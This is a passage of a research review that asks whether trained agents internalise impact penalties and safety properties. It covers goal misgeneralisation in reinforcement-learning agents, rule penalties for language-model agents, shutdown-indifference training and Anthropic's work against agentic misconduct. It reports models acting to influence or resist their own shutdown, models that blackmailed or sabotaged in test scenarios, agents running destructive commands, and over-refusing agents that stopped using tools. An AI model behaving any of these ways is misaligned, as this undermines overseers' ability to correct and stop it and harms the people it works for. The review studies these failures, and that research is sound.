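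No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained agents on an actual impact penalty and then tested them out of distribution. Two recent papers come close. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests whether learned care for another agent transfers to new worlds, and treats goal misgeneralisation as the failure to look for. Its method protects the other agent's future, whereas AUP protects the agent's own options. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) applies side-effect research to language-model agents that use software tools. Training them partly on examples of calls they should not make worked no better than training them on good examples alone. In held-out tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask.

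## Experiments on which goals trained agents pick up

Researchers have tested agents trained with other rewards out of distribution, but apparently nobody has done this with an impact penalty. In these experiments, the reward is correct and the agent does well in training, but in new situations it may competently pursue a different goal. Most of the rewards are for reaching objects and none penalises impact, so any conclusions about impact penalties drawn from these studies are inferences.

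### The coin and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported the first such results with neural networks in 2021. In one experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels of the video game CoinRun, all with a coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by accident.

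The 2021 experiments also included levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of one network had learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward.

An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that matches the reward imperfectly. In another of the 2021 experiments, an agent collected keys in a maze to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

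Small changes in training could prevent the failure in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent first trained with the coin always on the right generalised correctly after it kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

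### An agent that ignored a penalty it could observe

The early result most relevant to penalties comes from an agent that Shah and colleagues did not design to fail. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) had introduced it as able to learn from a companion and remember what it had learned after the companion left. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert guide sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

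Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a guide that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this guide too, incurring repeated penalties, and finished with a large negative score, far below that of a policy that moved at random. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent received its latest reward as an input at every step, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

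The likely explanation is that the agent's weights were fixed by the time of the test, so the penalty was only another number in its input. Every guide in training had been reliable, so the agent had never practised leaving a guide when that number turned negative. Its designers had also trained it to predict the guide's position, which may have made following easier to learn. To fix this, they suggested training with a wider range of guides.

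This suggests that showing a robot its impact penalty while it works would not by itself make it careful. The robot would also need training in situations where its usual habits incurred the penalty and it earned more reward by changing its behaviour in response.

Shah and colleagues also trained agents in a grid world where they gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster. Picking up a shield earned nothing, but it let the agent destroy a monster safely. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The first group had learned a protective habit from the collision penalty and kept it after the danger was gone. A robot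 trained on an impact penalty might similarly keep taking detours in a house with nothing to break.

Correct feedback can also come too late to prevent damage. In a third experiment, an agent that never stopped learning earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers allowed regrowth to stop, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover. If a robot has to cause irreversible damage before its reward discourages it, further training cannot undo that damage.

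### Preferences after one and two rounds of training

These demonstrations show that an agent can learn a proxy, but they give little help in predicting which one. Brown and Young studied this more systematically by training agents to move through small mazes towards an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. There were three colours and four shapes, so 12 possible goals. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 more trained on one goal and then another, with three million steps per round.

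Each agent then faced mazes containing two objects, which could include a new colour and two new shapes. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs to see which object it reached first. Nothing in training determined these choices, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

In fact their choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, in the way that chess ratings score players. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

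P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the scores. With a lead of 200 points, for example, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's usual choice in the rest. Leaving out near ties, the predictions were right 89.7% of the time. If a penalty produces equally coherent behaviour, testers could learn something about how a robot treats unfamiliar objects by testing it on a sample of them.

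Brown and Young found three patterns in the preferences:

- Some features mattered more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest.
- Early preferences persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it anything in the second round.
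- Existing preferences hindered new ones when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The features an agent picks up most readily may depend on details of its network and the images. Shape usually mattered more than colour here, but in one of the 2021 experiments an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An agent penalised for breaking vases could similarly associate the penalty with whichever feature of a vase its network picks up most readily, and designers may not know in advance which feature that is.

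### Predicting preferences from the order of training

Brown and Young also built a simple model of how these preferences form. It describes an agent by ten numbers, one value for each colour and shape, whereas the real network has 4.8 million weights. An object's value v is the sum of its colour and shape values, and the chance that the agent goes to it when it is the only object is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training on a goal raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 in their fitted model. The more salient of the goal's two features receives the larger share of the increase.

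The fixed level explains why old preferences get in the way of new ones. If we start all values at zero and let each round run to completion, the fitted numbers give:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, because it is red. The second round only has to add 0.83, and part of that goes to red. The value of the cross shape therefore ends up at 0.36, compared with 0.97 if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. If the order is reversed, the cross shape keeps most of the value it gained in the first round.

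Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. A version fitted only to agents with one round of training also predicted the behaviour of agents with two rounds much better than guessing did. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

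Suppose designers add an impact penalty after a robot has learned its task. If most vases stand on tables that the robot already avoids because bumping into them slows it down, it will rarely incur the penalty. The robot will then learn little about vases from the penalty, and may still break one on the open floor. Training with the penalty from the start might produce a stronger aversion to breaking vases.

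This inference is tentative. The order of training had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature, and a penalty may share no feature with what the robot learned from its task. In these experiments the second goal replaced the first, whereas designers usually keep the task reward and add a penalty to it. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, on one type of network, and only in mazes.

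The worthless objects are the study's nearest equivalent to something an agent should avoid. In the model, training pushes against a worthless object's features in proportion to the probability that the agent still chooses it. This push fades as the agent chooses the object less often, and the signal from a penalty fades in the same way.

### Searching for the levels that expose a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested how well existing training methods implement minimax regret. The aim is to train an agent on the distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy reduces its reward.

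The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, it has to find cheese that is usually on a dish, and in the third, it has to collect keys and open chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with additional runs at zero and 100%. The agents were tested on distinguishing levels.

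In the corner and keys worlds, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough. A small amount of variety therefore does not always work as well as the 2% did in CoinRun.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels where the agent seems to be doing much worse than it could, and train on those more often. PLR⊥ can only reuse levels that have already come up in training, while ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner world, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, provided it was given the best achievable score in each level. The researchers computed this score exactly, which designers usually can't do for a realistic task.

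PLR⊥ still often failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because it did not find enough of them to change what the agent learned. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

In the keys world, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from experience. It estimated regret by taking the best score the agent had ever achieved in a level and subtracting the agent's current average. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it still opens one each time, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more, so ACCEL passes over the kind of level the agent most needs to practise.

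With a penalised reward, minimax regret training would search for rooms where the robot does avoidable damage. It would not push the robot towards idleness in a room where every worthwhile route breaks something, because a robot that takes the best of those routes has no regret. But if the robot has never found a room's safe route, breaking the vase will look like the best it can do there. A learned AUP penalty may also be wrong in exactly the rare rooms this search finds.

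### When reward fails to teach what it depends on

A network can also learn neither the intended goal nor a successful proxy. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, separated these outcomes by giving agents tasks with a hidden state that he could calculate exactly. In the simplest task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol; otherwise, the symbol is random. The agent earns a reward only if the finished sequence contains an even number of 1s. The hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, which the agent has to work out from the symbols it has seen.

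The best possible success rate is 75%, because an agent that identifies the state correctly always wins when it chooses the last symbol and wins half the time when it doesn't. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 67% of the best possible rate. Allchin compared each agent's success with these figures. He also trained a simple classifier (a probe) to read the hidden state from the network's activity. The same kind of network learned to output the state perfectly when he trained it directly on that task, so any failure to learn the state from reward was not due to a lack of capacity.

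With a basic learning algorithm, the agents scored no better than random play on the even-or-odd task, and the probe could not recover the state. Five times as much training did not help on this task, but on a similar task with three states it raised the score from 51% to 95% of the best possible, and the network learned much more of the state. PPO did better on both tasks, though its results varied considerably between runs.

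The even-or-odd task is hard to learn because no symbol makes the earlier ones irrelevant. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so two sequences in different states stay in different states when the same symbols follow. If the agent only had to make the last symbol a 0, it could forget everything before it. Allchin suggests that random later symbols also hide the effect of an early choice. After even one random symbol, the final count of 1s is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent did before, unless the agent responds to that symbol.

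He then trained PPO agents on 153 new tasks, with five runs on each. No symbol ever merged two states in 103 of the tasks, and the agents failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of these. They also failed in 20 of the other 50. The agents still reached at least 85% of the best possible score in only 2 of the 106 failures, so successful shortcuts were rare. The failures typically reflected weak learning, with a median score of 48%.

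This is partly reassuring, because a robot that failed this way would probably do badly on its penalised reward in training, where designers could see it. But these tasks had few easy shortcuts, unlike a room full of red vases, where there is an obvious one.

An impact penalty can depend on hidden state too. Suppose a robot has a button that toggles a light in another room, and it loses points if it leaves the light different from how it found it. To know whether the light has changed, the robot must remember whether it has pressed the button an even number of times, and the penalty alone may not teach it to keep track.

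A network may have the right information but not use it well. On a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, Allchin's probe could read much of the state, but the agent reached only 41% of the best score. On a related task, he edited the network's activity to represent a different state and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. In some runs the action matched in up to 47% of cases, but in others it matched no more often than after a random edit. Likewise, a robot could keep an accurate record of its impact that had little effect on its actions.

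Making the hidden state easier to observe helped considerably. On a task with five states, Allchin gave the agent an extra signal that revealed the state at 10% of steps and was random noise otherwise. Agents given this signal reached 90% of the best score. When they were also trained to predict the signal, they reached 93% and the probe recovered more of the state. Designers of a penalised robot might occasionally show it how far the house has departed from the baseline, so that it needn't infer this from the penalty alone.

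## Experiments that penalise language-model agents for harmful actions

Language models train on a lot of text about damage, such as deleted files, before they receive any penalty, so they may generalise from a penalty better than agents in mazes do. Three studies from 2026 offer some evidence on this, although none used an impact penalty in the strict sense.

### Penalties for listed actions

Li and Shi study agents that make phone calls for customers. Such an agent can settle a billing dispute and still be unusable because it called someone outside business hours. They call a rule about calling hours "outcome-neutral" because following or breaking it does not determine whether the task succeeds, so a reward for success cannot teach the agent to follow it.

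The method adds a rule engine, a program that checks each action and the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the engine penalises only that action. If the action does something the rules require, such as reading a file before changing it, the agent earns a credit. The agent still earns the same reward for finishing the task.

The first tests used artificial system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that has just been refused. Agents trained only on success solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method also solved them, and broke no rules in nearly all episodes on new instances of the tasks. The result held for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

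The more realistic test used TerminalBench, where every action is a real command in an isolated computer system. The rule engine penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete whole directories or drop a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a small model, Qwen3-4B:

| | Trained on success only | Trained with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
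| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between runs. The agent took about three times as many productive actions as before, so it had not become idle. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.93 to 0.05. Some of the extra activity may be due to the credits rather than the penalties, because the credits reward useful moves directly.

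The main weakness of this result is that the agent fails nine tasks in ten. Such an agent gives up little by avoiding destructive commands, whereas a capable agent might find that one is the quickest way to finish a task. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in stronger models but have not tested this. The agent also still averages 0.66 violations per episode, or about two destructive actions in every three episodes, which would be unacceptable on a real database.

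### How a penalty can make an agent stop

A penalty on its own can teach an agent to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They penalised each step that contained an error and gave no reward for a finished proof. The success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing. When they added a reward for progress in the proof, two of three runs still collapsed, and the third reached a 100% success rate.

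A reward for success normally stops a penalised agent from learning to do nothing, but an agent that rarely succeeds receives little of that reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each solved task, solves 12% of them and commits an average of 3.7 violations per attempt. If the penalties are subtracted from the reward, giving up scores better than continuing as before once the penalty per violation exceeds 0.12/3.7, or about 0.03. Continuing without violations would score better still, but training can reinforce that behaviour only if it occurs in some attempts. When every attempt fails, the attempts differ only in their penalties. Doing very little is an easy way to keep the penalty low, so the agent learns to do that.

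The choice of rules also matters. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, generic rules, such as confirming before a risky call, led to the same collapse within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse if the penalties and credits faded out early. A correct change requires the lookup anyway, so following the rule helps with the task.

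Even with these better rules, average performance was no higher than with training on success alone. It was still difficult to work out which of several permitted changes the customer wanted, and no general rule could specify that. An impact penalty has a similar difficulty, because whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the task required.

### Demonstrations, fading out and false alarms

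Penalties and credits also cannot teach an action that the agent never tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent must read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the system reports a successful write but changes nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method based only on reward ended with no successes. After one demonstration of the correct procedure, the trained model succeeded on every held-out case.

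Because the full method includes demonstrations, it is harder to tell what the penalty contributes. In an ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, agents trained with the penalty but without the credits and demonstrations were not reliably both successful and compliant. The ablation did not test the credits and demonstrations without the penalty, so compliant examples might explain much of the full method's effect.

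The method fades out the penalties and credits once an agent complies almost always. On a chain of file operations, agents that trained with full penalties and credits to the end drifted into long episodes padded with compliant steps and ended with a lower success rate.

Fading out the penalty also mildly tests whether the agent has internalised it, because from then on only success earns reward. An agent that complied only while it was penalised for violations could start breaking the rules again. But breaking a rule that doesn't affect the outcome earns no extra reward, so the remaining reward doesn't encourage violations. A harder test would fade out the penalty for an action that makes the task quicker. Li and Shi note that in real phone work, breaking rules often raises the apparent success rate.

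Li and Shi's rule engine applies its rules without error, which is an advantage over a learned AUP penalty. They tried replacing it with the model's own judgment of whether it had broken a rule. This judge caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. Agents penalised by the rule engine ended with 0.38 violations per episode and solved 33% of their tasks, while agents penalised by the judge ended with 0.94 violations and solved none. A judge that stayed fixed during training did equally badly, so they attribute the poor results to the judge's false alarms.

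This evidence is weak because there were only three runs of each kind. The reported success rate of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47, would result if one run always succeeded and the other two never did. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about AUP in large environments, where a network has to estimate the penalty and will make mistakes.

### Did the agents learn more than the rules?

All these experiments, including those in the appendices, counted only violations of the rules that the agents had trained on, so none tested a kind of harm that the rule engine had not penalised. The results therefore show that agents can learn a list of rules and follow them in new instances of familiar tasks. An agent that had learned to avoid certain strings of text, such as the usual command for deleting a directory, could have produced the same figures as one that had learned to avoid destroying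 data.

Separating the two would not be hard. Researchers could penalise deleting directories and dropping databases in training, then count how often the agent loses data in other ways, such as overwriting a file with an empty one, in tasks where doing so is the fastest route. Since the commands run on a real file system, researchers could also compare the files before and after each episode to catch damage that no rule describes.

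### Training models not to care when they are shut down

One study did test a trained safety property in a new kind of situation, although the property is unrelated to damage. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to be indifferent to how long they run, following a proposal by Thornley (2025) in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. An agent that prefers longer runs has a reason to resist shutdown, so Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition called POST. When offered runs of different lengths, such an agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

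The reward that trains this is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent faces the same situation many times, 32 in these experiments, and has no memory of its earlier choices. In round i its reward is

δ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the agent's score and m is the best possible score in a run of the length it chose. There are k lengths to choose from, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in the first four rounds. In round five, choosing the long run again multiplies the reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while choosing the short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent cannot alternate because it does not know what it chose before, so the best policy is to choose each length half the time. Dividing by m removes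 the advantage a long run would have from offering more points.

Cullen and colleagues first tried DReST in small grid worlds where a button delays shutdown. They tested the agents on 200 separate levels, none of which was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training level. Agents trained on ordinary reward nearly always chose the same episode length. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness that reaches 1 for an even split between two lengths, which is equivalent to a split of roughly 79 to 21. They also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for the agents trained on ordinary reward.

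### Paying to influence shutdown

The experiments with language models are more relevant to whether an agent internalises a penalty. The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports training four open models on 2,048 written prompts. A typical prompt describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and lets the model choose an earlier or later shutdown and stronger or weaker work. The result of each choice is certain.

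In the out-of-distribution test, the outcomes of the model's choices are uncertain. One prompt gives the model a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9, for an expected score of 5.1. The model can instead spend time on a script that raises the chance of the late shutdown to 75%. Writing the script lowers the score by 2 points at either shutdown time but raises the expected score to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5. A model that maximises expected score would write the script, while a model indifferent to the length of its run would not, because it would score lower at either length.

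Unlike the impact-penalty experiments, this test gives the model a different kind of decision from those in training, does not penalise the wrong answer, and awards more points for it. The table shows how often the models chose to influence shutdown. The default models had the same training as the DReST models, but with an ordinary reward for the task score. In the low-gain test, influencing shutdown raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

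| Model | Main test: default | Main test: DReST | Low-gain test: default | Low-gain test: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered the rate at which all four models gave something up to influence their shutdown, so some of the trained property carried over. But on the main test, every model still did this at least about two thirds of the time. The reductions were larger on the low-gain test, which Cullen and colleagues added after noticing that the effect was strongest when there was little to gain.

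An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a much stronger effect, with the average probability of influencing shutdown falling from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers later found that the order of the options in the prompts had partly caused some of their results. They repeated the experiments with the order randomised and with larger models that reason before they answer. The correction shows that an irrelevant feature, such as an option's place in a list, can make a model appear to have a trained property.

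DReST rewards random choices, so it might simply have made the models more random about everything. The control questions count against this. In one control, influencing shutdown lowers both the expected score and the score at each length, so there is no reason to do it. If gpt-oss-20b had become random enough to explain its fall from 94.4% to 75.4%, its rate on this control should have risen from 6.1% to about 25%. It rose to 7.8%. More randomness also cannot push a rate from above 50% to below it, as happened with Qwen3-14B on the low-gain test. (Granite's 48.3% is too close to 50% to count, given how much its training runs varied.)

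There are reasons to expect less from an impact penalty. The length of a run is easy to observe, so designers can reward agents accurately, and indifference to length is a simple condition. Thornley has suggested that both facts make POST easier to instil than other safety properties, though Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared it with any. Impact is neither simple nor easy to observe. Thornley also proves that an agent satisfying POST and some further conditions would not give anything up to change the length of its run, which gave a theoretical reason to expect the models to pass this test. No comparable theorem shows that an agent that spares vases will also spare ornaments. The models also only had to write down a decision about an imaginary shutdown, which may not predict what they would do as agents with control of a computer.

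### What indifference to shutdown costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that DReST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 2 points in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a longer one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, while an agent that picks a length at random averages 51. This loss grows without limit as more points are added to the longer run. The agent that picks at random still gets the maximum usefulness score in these experiments, because the measure compares it only with the best performance at the length it chose.

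Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that its actions affect how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. There appears to be no direct reply to Thorstad's paper, but Thornley had already argued that agents of this kind can be useful. The proof mentioned above leads to a condition called Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses option X over option Y whenever

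Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the value of X if the run lasts for length l, and the sum covers the lengths that are possible under both options. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. The agent therefore behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die. Such a person can still plan and work hard.

This answers only part of the objection. In a task where the agent can't influence its running time, indifference to that time need not make it less useful. It becomes less useful when more time would help and it would have to act to get it. Some loss in those cases is hard to avoid, because a willingness to give something up for more time could lead an agent to resist shutdown. People could grant extra time themselves when a task deserves it. The size of the loss in practice is unknown, because nobody has yet measured the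 ordinary usefulness of language models trained this way.

### Good examples and bad examples

The tool-use study, *Small agents should know what their tools do*, deals with behaviour much closer to avoiding side effects. Its agents work as office assistants with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks. Each tool is labelled as computing something, reading data, making a change that can be corrected later, or doing something that cannot be undone. Sending an email is in the last group because the recipients will have read it. The agent must propose any action that cannot be undone and wait for the user to confirm it. A program replays the agent's calls and counts violations, so the count does not depend on anyone's judgment.

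The researchers first trained small models on examples of good behaviour, then continued the training in several ways from the same starting point. Two methods lowered the probability of a particular bad call at the point where it had occurred, a third trained on pairs of good and bad calls, and a control group trained only on good examples. None of the methods that used bad examples did better than the control on any held-out set of tasks. This result comes from a corrected version of the comparison, because the first round failed when the training losses were scaled incorrectly.

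Different comparisons may explain the apparent conflict with the large fall in violations on TerminalBench. Li and Shi compared their method with training on success alone, which gave the agents no information about the rules. The office agents had already seen examples of good behaviour, so they may have been making few of the mistakes that the bad examples were meant to suppress. The penalties on TerminalBench also applied to the agent's own actions during training, whereas a program constructed the office agents' bad examples in advance, and a given agent may never have been inclined to make those calls. The results suggest that a penalty helps most when a model often does the harmful thing and has seen no examples of better behaviour.

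The study also tested how far good behaviour learned in training carried over to new settings. One test used unfamiliar kinds of office task and added irrelevant tools, and another used an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. Training raised Qwen3-4B's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones, and from 74% to 83% in the shop.

The habit of asking first transferred less well. It depended on the names of the tools, and the models lost much of it when the tools were new. An assistant that asks before deleting a calendar event might therefore cancel an order without asking. Adding the effect labels, which the models had not seen in training, to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

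Thorstad is more optimistic about this kind of generalisation. He argues that current models learn concepts such as theft, so a model that refuses to steal an ordinary snake will probably refuse to steal an albino one, even if its training never included that case. The office agents did not extend their caution as easily from one irreversible action to another, though larger models may well behave as Thorstad expects.

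The researchers also found something like the inaction trap without any penalty. Public collections of tool-use examples contain many stock refusals, and training on them taught a small model not to use tools. Its accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an independent benchmark, fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Its results on the office tasks still looked perfect, so a test drawn from the training tasks would not have revealed the problem. Filtering out the refusals raised the accuracy back to 84.8%.

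### How far the evidence reaches

The studies differ both in what training discouraged and in how far the test moved from the training conditions:

| What training discouraged | Most demanding test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on a list of rules | New instances of the training tasks, with the same rules | Almost no violations |
| Repeatedly choosing runs of the same length | A new kind of decision, in which influencing shutdown earns points | Models influenced shutdown less often, but still usually did |
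| Irreversible tool calls without confirmation | Unfamiliar tools in an online shop | Task skills carried over, but much of the habit of confirming did not |

The rule-penalty study supports the claim that a policy can keep a penalty low on a held-out test. The shutdown study comes closest to testing internalisation, because its models had to decline extra points in an unfamiliar kind of decision with no penalty running, which they did with partial success. The office study also included an out-of-distribution test, but the behaviour it tested came from good examples, and penalising bad calls added nothing. None of the three studies established whether anything inside the network tracks harm and controls which actions it chooses. All the models were also small by commercial standards, with at most about 30 billion weights, and larger models may generalise differently from the same training.

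## Evidence from the training and testing of commercial models

Developers of commercial models do not report training them on a formal impact penalty, with a baseline and a measure of distance from it. Their evidence therefore bears on internalising a penalty only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because developers train models to avoid certain kinds of harm in some situations and then check whether the models avoid them in others. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own Claude models.

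### Refusals and reasons

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional situations, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this behaviour in its own models.

The researchers measured the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, in which an agent with a strong goal has the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4. They then generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like these and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had refrained from misconduct. This training lowered the rate only to 15%.

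They then produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in these examples too, but it reasoned about its values more often. After training on the new examples, the rate fell to about 3%.

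The most efficient examples hardly resembled the test at all. In these, a user describes a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The table gives the results, with the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
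|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on refusals in scenarios similar to the test improved the test score but not held-out measures. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

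The household robot's designers would make the same mistake if they responded to the broken ornament by adding ornaments to the training rooms. They would also no longer be able to use ornaments to test whether the robot avoids damage it wasn't trained to avoid.

### Why the better examples worked

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions, and one of their experiments partly supports this. A Claude model drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely below where it started. Replacing actions with advice therefore achieved little by itself. But the rewriting could have changed the advice in several ways at once, including its conclusions and tone, so the experiment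 does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

If reasons are what matters, an impact penalty is at a disadvantage. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce whole examples, including the explanations. A penalty affects the weights only through a single number, Ψ, which contains no explanation of what was wrong with the action.

This disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. When a model reasons before it acts, some of its attempts will include good reasons, and a penalty that favours those attempts will strengthen the reasoning along with the action. Penalising the reasoning itself is riskier, because a model can learn to hide bad reasoning and still act on it.

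### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged it by accident, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible, because most of Claude 4's safety training was chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of the scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

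In another set of experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also made the training more varied by adding tool descriptions and a wider range of instructions to ordinary safety chats. This produced a small but significant improvement, even though the chats never required the tools.

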